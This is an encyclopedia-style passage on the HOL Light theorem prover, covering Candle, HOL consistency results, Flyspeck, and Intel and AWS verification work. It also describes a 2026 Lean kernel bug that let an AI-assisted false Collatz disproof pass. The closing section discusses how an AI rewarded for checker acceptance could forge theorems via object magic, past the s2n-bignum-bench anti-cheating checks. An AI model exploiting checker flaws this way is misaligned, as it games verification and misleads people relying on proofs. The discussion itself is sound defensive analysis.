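The final theorem guarantees that everything the machine code sends to one special output channel is a theorem that follows by the rules of higher-order logic. Ordinary output cannot have this guarantee, because a user's program can print any text, including "⊢ F". To use the special channel, the user calls `Kernel.print_thm`, as CakeML's *The Candle Interactive Theorem Prover* explains. The channel's output is hard to read but unambiguous, and it includes the definitions and axioms in force, so a reader can see whether the user added a suspicious axiom.

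The theorem assumes that the machine code is loaded into memory correctly and that the processor behaves as its mathematical model does. It still holds if Candle runs out of memory and stops early. The guarantee also depends on HOL4 having checked the proof correctly. Concluding that a statement is true because it follows by the rules requires the assumptions about sets from Kumar and colleagues.

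None of this applies to HOL Light running on OCaml, so users have to move their work to Candle to benefit. In 2022 Candle could run most of the files that HOL Light loads at startup. Abrahamsson and his co-authors had to change some files because CakeML lacked OCaml features such as record types and a comparison function that works on values of any type.

### Where HOL needs a stronger assumption

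Harrison's two results show that HOL can verify a version of itself that lacks the axiom of infinity, but needs an extra assumption to verify the version that includes it. In *HOL in HOL*, Benzmüller and Kirchner (2026) examine where that assumption becomes necessary. They worked in Isabelle/HOL on a simpler version of the logic, without type variables, the choice operator ε or rules of definition. Their results apply only to the logic, not to the code of any prover.

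An endless list of sentences can express that there are infinitely many individuals: there is at least one individual, there are at least two, at least three, and so on. Isabelle/HOL can prove that this list is consistent. Any proof of a contradiction would use only finitely many of the sentences, and those are all true in a finite model with enough individuals.

HOL Light's axiom of infinity is instead a single sentence that requires a certain function on individuals to exist. It is false in every finite model, so the previous argument no longer works. An infinite model of the usual kind has to fit all its types into one Isabelle/HOL type, and Isabelle/HOL cannot prove that any of its types is large enough. For the logic with infinity and choice, Gödel's theorem rules out every other approach. Benzmüller and Kirchner argue these last two points only in prose, but Isabelle has checked all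 their numbered theorems.

They also show that the axiom is stronger than the whole list of sentences. It implies every sentence on the list, but there is a model in which they are all true and the axiom is false. In that model, a function type does not have to contain every possible function. There are infinitely many individuals, but the function that the axiom calls for is missing.

To prove the full logic consistent, Benzmüller and Kirchner use an Isabelle library that adds the axioms of standard set theory. Their proof relies on only seven properties of the sets in that library. Every type in the resulting model is a set reachable from the natural numbers by taking the set of all subsets finitely many times. These sets are a small part of what mathematicians ordinarily assume to exist.

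### The Lean bug of July 2026

A bug in Lean, another proof assistant, tested the case for small kernels. Lean has a richer logic than HOL, and its kernel checks stored proof objects. Unlike HOL Light's kernel, Lean's kernel has built-in support for recursive types.

On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an apparent disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with the help of AI. The conjecture is that repeatedly applying the Collatz function to any positive whole number eventually gives 1. Lean's kernel accepted the disproof, which had no visible gaps. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of "false" and reported the kernel bug. Lean's developers posted a fix within about an hour, according to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) by de Moura, Lean's chief architect.

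The bug was in the code for nested inductive types, such as a tree in which each node holds a list of smaller trees. To process one of these types, the kernel generates an auxiliary type. If the original type had a parameter that none of its data used, the parameter disappeared at this stage without being checked. The disproof exploited this by putting a badly typed expression in such a parameter. Lean's normal input system would have rejected the expression, but a program can bypass that system and send a declaration directly to the kernel.

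The disproof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker for Lean proofs that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Nanoda did check the parameter, but it had an unrelated bug. It did not verify the type name in expressions that extract one component of a structure, so it accepted an expression in the disproof that it should have rejected. The bug had been fixed a week before the report about Lean. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report of the nanoda bug.

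In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) argues that kernels like Lean's contain too much. He notes that recursive functions with pattern matching caused several soundness bugs in the Rocq proof assistant's kernel. He prefers to construct recursive types and functions outside the kernel, as provers for higher-order logic do, though he admits that this is tedious. He concedes that Isabelle has had soundness bugs and recommends HOL Light or HOL4 to anyone whose main concern is soundness, with Candle as the ultimate choice.

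Paulson also thinks proof objects are not worth the memory they take up. He compares storing them to towing a spare car everywhere, only to find that it doesn't work when the first breaks down. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a prover's kernel had missed.

De Moura draws the opposite conclusion about independent checking. The false proof needed two bugs in two programs, and an up-to-date copy of nanoda would have rejected it. After the incident, Daniel Selsam at OpenAI used an AI specialised in cybersecurity to help look for more errors in Lean's kernel. The search found several, and nanoda caught all of them. This answers Paulson's point about the lack of examples, although these errors came from a deliberate search rather than ordinary use.

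A second checker helps only if its code is independent. Lean4lean, another implementation of Lean's kernel, had the same bug as the original because its author, Mario Carneiro, had adapted the relevant code from it. Carneiro is also proving lean4lean correct, but the proof did not yet cover recursive types. De Moura says finishing that part would have exposed the bug.

Some people suggested preventing such attacks by restricting which programs users can run inside Lean. De Moura rejects this because an attacker could also write Lean's compiled files directly or alter its memory. He thinks the kernel has to reject bad declarations on its own, in a separate process, which proof objects make possible. In a normal HOL Light session, proof scripts are OCaml programs that run in the same process as the kernel, where they can use object magic. This matters little to people who write their own proofs,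 but it is a weakness when the proof comes from a person or AI system that the reader has no reason to trust.

The Lean bug supports Paulson's argument for keeping recursive types out of the kernel, because a similar mistake in HOL Light's `define_type` could not have produced a false theorem. The bug is much weaker support for his argument against proof objects, since a prover such as HOL Light can have a small kernel and still export its proofs for others to check.

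## What was built on the kernel, and who uses it

Most of HOL Light lies outside the kernel, in derived rules, tactics and a large library of theorems.

### Tactics and automated proof

Derived rules such as SYM turn known theorems into new ones. People looking for a proof usually start from the goal instead, which HOL Light supports with tactics. A tactic replaces a goal with simpler goals and supplies a function that turns theorems for the simpler goals into a theorem for the original one.

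In his 2009 overview, Harrison gives a short example, the proof that m + n = n + m for all natural numbers m and n:

`INDUCT_TAC THEN ASM_REWRITE_TAC[ADD_CLAUSES]`

1. INDUCT_TAC sets up a proof by induction on m. It leaves two goals: 0 + n = n + 0, and (m + 1) + n = n + (m + 1) on the assumption that m + n = n + m.
2. THEN applies the next tactic to both goals.
3. ASM_REWRITE_TAC simplifies each goal using its assumptions and ADD_CLAUSES, an earlier theorem that collects basic facts such as 0 + n = n. The goal for 0 becomes n = n. The other goal becomes (m + n) + 1 = (n + m) + 1, and the assumption makes its two sides identical.
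4. HOL Light runs the functions that the tactics supplied. These produce theorems for the two simpler goals and combine them by induction into the final theorem.

A faulty tactic, like a faulty derived rule, cannot produce a false theorem.

Some tactics search for a whole proof by themselves. MESON_TAC does this for first-order logic, in which one can quantify over individuals but not over functions or predicates, using a search method called model elimination. Harrison uses it to prove that exactly one x satisfies x = f(g(x)) if and only if exactly one y satisfies y = g(f(y)). The user doesn't have to point out that g turns any solution for x into a solution for y, and that f turns it back.

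Besides REAL_ARITH for linear arithmetic, Harrison wrote a procedure that proves nonlinear inequalities by looking for sums of squares. For example, a² + b² ≥ 2ab follows from a² + b² − 2ab = (a − b)², since a square is never negative. As with Maxima, an outside program can do the search.

Harrison warns that such short examples are misleading. Proofs often need long, complicated sequences of steps, and finding them takes "considerable persistence". The finished scripts can be hard to read or adapt to a slightly different theorem, because they are OCaml programs that list what to do rather than what each step proves. Mizar and some later provers use a declarative style, in which the script states the intermediate results. In his 2015 slides, Harrison says declarative scripts are easier to read, change and move between provers, but wordier and harder to automate. He also shows part of his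 script for the prime number theorem beside a page of *Principia Mathematica* from 1910, and doubts that formal proofs have become any easier for non-experts to follow.

The spartan interface is another cost. The 2025 tutorial by Harrison and Lee warns newcomers that working at OCaml's prompt may feel "somewhat alien".

### Floating-point arithmetic at Intel

Harrison verified floating-point arithmetic at Intel from 1998 to 2017. Intel had a strong reason to invest in this because an error in the division instruction of some early Pentium processors had led it to set aside $475 million. Harrison and his colleagues used HOL Light to verify algorithms for division, square roots and functions such as log and sin. These proofs constantly used HOL Light's existing library of real analysis, and Harrison could write his own derived rules for tasks such as adding up bounds on rounding errors.

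The proofs sometimes led to better algorithms. *Learning about Computer Arithmetic by Formally Verifying It* (Harrison, 2025) gives an example from division. Suppose q is very close to a/b, and y approximates 1/b. The algorithm computes the remainder r = a − bq and then the improved quotient q + ry. Markstein proved that the result is correctly rounded if y is the correctly rounded value of 1/b. Harrison's version only requires the relative error of y to be below 1/2ᵖ. This condition allows more efficient algorithms, and the proof is shorter.

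Even the specifications needed care. Engineers usually state the error of a function such as sin in "units in the last place", the gap between neighbouring floating-point numbers. That gap changes at every power of two, and Harrison shows that two well-known definitions of the unit give unintuitive results there. Outsiders cannot rerun the Intel proofs because Intel never made them public.

### The Kepler conjecture

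In pure mathematics, Thomas Hales used HOL Light to prove the Jordan curve theorem (a closed curve that never crosses itself divides the plane into an inside and an outside). Harrison used it to prove the prime number theorem (the number of primes up to n, divided by n/log n, approaches 1 as n grows).

The largest mathematical project was Flyspeck, a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture. Kepler stated in 1611 that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than the way grocers stack oranges, which fills π/√18 of it, or about 74%. Hales and Samuel Ferguson found a proof in 1998, with 300 pages of mathematics and 40,000 lines of computer code. After four years, the referees reported that they could not certify it and had run out of energy. Hales announced Flyspeck in January 2003, and his team finished it on August 10, 2014.

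Hales, Adams and colleagues (2015), in *A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, describe the result. They take balls of radius 1 and prove that for any packing there is a constant c such that a sphere of radius r ≥ 1 contains at most

πr³/√18 + cr²

of the balls' centres. As r grows, the second term becomes negligible compared with the first, which gives Kepler's bound.

The proof assumes that a counterexample exists and reduces it to a few balls around a central one. The arrangement of those balls determines a graph with very restrictive properties, called a tame graph. A computer lists all the tame graphs, and linear programs show that none can come from a counterexample. The proof relies on nearly a thousand nonlinear inequalities for its numerical estimates.

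| Part of the proof | Prover | Checking time |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical text | HOL Light | about 5 hours |
| Nonlinear inequalities | HOL Light | about 5,000 processor hours |
| List of tame graphs | Isabelle/HOL | less than a day |
| Linear programs | HOL Light | less than a day |

No single session checked the whole Flyspeck proof. The main HOL Light theorem covers the text of the proof and the linear programs, but assumes the inequalities and the list of graphs. The team proved the inequalities in many parallel HOL Light sessions. Gertrud Bauer and Tobias Nipkow verified the list of graphs in Isabelle/HOL, so a reader has to trust both provers and trust that the statement about graphs means the same in each. Flyspeck also used an Isabelle feature that runs logical definitions as ordinary ML code and accepts the results as theorems, which requires more trust than step-by-step inference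 in a kernel. The team did, however, check the main theorem a second time in HOL Zero, another prover for the same logic.

While formalizing the proof, the team corrected hundreds of small errors. The most significant error was in the hardest part of the original text, and Hales had to repair the argument. Because the formal proof follows a reworked version, Hales and colleagues do not claim that the 1998 proof or its code is free of errors.

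The project also greatly expanded HOL Light's library, especially in geometry, topology and integration. One tool from this library automates the "without loss of generality" step common in geometry proofs. It lets users choose convenient coordinate axes and proves that the choice makes no difference.

### Cryptography at Amazon

Harrison began similar work at Amazon Web Services (AWS) in 2018. There he developed s2n-bignum, an open-source library of arithmetic routines for cryptography, which AWS uses in its main cryptographic library, AWS-LC. Cryptography often uses integers hundreds of bits long, which a program must store across several 64-bit words. The library has routines for arithmetic on these integers in both ARM and x86 machine code.

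These routines have to be secure as well as correct and fast. If the running time depends on a secret key, an attacker may be able to work out the key by timing the program. For example, a routine may need to subtract p from n if n ≥ p. Skipping the subtraction when n is smaller than p saves time and so reveals something about n. An s2n-bignum routine always subtracts, but it subtracts 0 when n is smaller than p. A compiler might turn this back into the faster version, which is one reason Harrison works directly in machine code.

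A typical theorem concerns a routine that multiplies two numbers modulo 2²⁵⁵ − 19. As AWS Labs' *s2n-bignum* explains, the theorem has three parts:

- At the start, the routine's code is in memory and its inputs are two numbers m and n.
- The routine eventually returns to its caller, with mn mod (2²⁵⁵ − 19) in the output area.
- Only that area and certain listed registers and flags can differ at the end.

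The proof covers the exact bytes that the build process produces, so users don't have to trust a compiler or assembler. They still have to trust a formal model of the processor, which the developers wrote by hand from the ARM and Intel manuals. The developers test the model by running random instructions on it and on real hardware, for 30 minutes on eight cores in each round of automated tests.

Some of the algorithms would be hard to trust without a formal proof. One of them, by Daniel J. Bernstein and Bo-Yin Yang, computes modular inverses by repeating a simple step. To keep the running time constant, the program must repeat the step a fixed number of times, and it is difficult to prove that a given number is always enough. Bernstein learned HOL Light and proved the bound himself.

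A routine can return the right answer and still be insecure, for example by reading memory outside its inputs. Since late 2025 the library has therefore also included proofs that the instructions executed and the addresses accessed do not depend on secret data, and that all memory accesses stay within the declared areas. According to *Soundness of s2n-bignum Formal Verification* (2026), Harrison's account of what the proofs assume, these proofs cover the functions that AWS-LC uses, with one exception whose running time varies by design. The proofs do not cover attacks that exploit speculative execution, in which a processor runs instructions before determining whether they are needed.

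*Relational Hoare Logic for Realistically Modelled Machine Code* (Mazzucato, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to compare two runs of a program, or two programs, in HOL Light. It can show that two runs with different secrets behave alike, or that a heavily optimised routine gives the same results as a simpler one that is easier to verify.

Rao, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *s2n-bignum-bench*, extracted 2,284 theorems from the library and classed 859 of them as statements that a routine is correct. The longest proofs take hours to check. The library began with arithmetic for elliptic curves and has since expanded to other kinds of cryptography. Amazon Web Services' *Formally verified AES-XTS* describes adding an encryption method whose proof was the largest in the library at the time.

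AWS also uses HOL Light for two newer standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, which are meant to resist attacks by quantum computers. In a May 2026 talk, Amazon Web Services (2026) counted 36 HOL Light proofs for ML-KEM assembly code and 27 for ML-DSA. The assembly code is part of larger C programs, which AWS checks with a different tool. For ML-KEM, people compare the two sets of specifications by hand, so no machine-checked proof covers the whole program. *Formally Verified Post-Quantum Cryptography at Scale* reports that the verified ML-KEM code runs 2.08 to 2.78 times as fast as earlier versions on Amazon's Graviton processors.

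### HOL Light since 1996

Harrison moved HOL Light from CAML Light to OCaml, and has tried it on OCaml versions from 3.04 to 5.2.0. His May 2015 slides still pointed users to Google Code for the installation guide, but by January 2017 the project's home page pointed them to GitHub.

Users once had to build several components themselves to install HOL Light. Hendrik Tews later provided a ready-made package for Debian, and version 3.0 made HOL Light available through OPAM, the OCaml package manager. The package page lists Harrison and Juneyoung Lee, a colleague at AWS, as maintainers. A plugin for the Visual Studio Code editor can send proof steps to HOL Light one at a time, undo a step and show documentation.

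Starting HOL Light takes about two minutes because it re-proves its basic library each time. Users can avoid the wait by saving a snapshot of a running session. They can also compile their proofs, which makes them run faster and reveals syntax errors before the proof starts. In the README, Harrison warns that compiling adds a little to the trusted code. A script has to merge the proof's files into one, and a mistake in that script could change what HOL Light checks.

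### Users and their libraries

GitHub listed 15 contributors to HOL Light in October 2025, but this count leaves out people who publish their work separately. One such work is HOLMS, a library for modal logic, which deals with notions such as necessity and possibility. *Growing a Modular Framework for Modal Systems* (Bilotta, 2025) describes the library, which has nearly 6,000 lines of code. For four systems of modal logic, HOLMS can try to prove a statement automatically or construct a counterexample. One of these systems, GL, treats "necessary" as "provable", which helps logicians study what a formal theory can prove about itself.

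HOL Light shares its logic and many of its ideas with HOL4, ProofPower and HOL Zero. The less closely related Isabelle/HOL has a similar logic with extra features and gives users more help with writing proofs.

Freek Wiedijk's list *Formalizing 100 Theorems* gives a rough comparison of the libraries of HOL Light and other provers. In September 2026, HOL Light and Isabelle each had 95 of the theorems, ahead of Lean with 83 and Rocq with 80. Wiedijk calls the choice of theorems "rather arbitrary" and most of them elementary, so the count is a poor guide to how much advanced mathematics each library covers. It is also a poor guide to the number of users, since Harrison himself wrote the HOL Light proofs of the first eleven theorems on the list, while Lean's came from many people.

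### Proofs written by AI

AI systems have begun to write HOL Light proofs. In February 2026, Bernstein (2026) pointed to an addition to HOL Light's repository in which a language model had translated proofs from mathematics textbooks. He gave it as an example of what people do when they trust the proof checker enough.

Rao and colleagues, including Harrison and Lee, wrote s2n-bignum-bench, which tests whether AI can prove the library's theorems. They argue that success in competition mathematics does not show that a model can reason about real machine code. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex one attempt at each of the 2,284 theorems. At its higher effort setting, it proved 121 (5.3%), but none of the 859 that state that a routine is correct.

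The test was hard because the model was given only the statement and one worked example, and could not run HOL Light to test its attempts. Two thirds of its answers failed because they were not valid code. Rao and colleagues present the score as a first baseline rather than an estimate of what current models can do, and models have improved greatly since.

The benchmark also has to guard against cheating, so its software compares HOL Light's list of axioms before and after each attempt, which exposes any proof that adds an axiom, and rejects answers that contain more than a single OCaml expression. Comparing axioms would not reveal a theorem forged with object magic, which adds no axiom. In his account of s2n-bignum's assumptions, Harrison plays down the risk from bugs in OCaml because "proof engineers are not adversarial" and could only trigger one by accident. His reasoning may not hold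 for an AI system rewarded whenever the checker accepts a proof.
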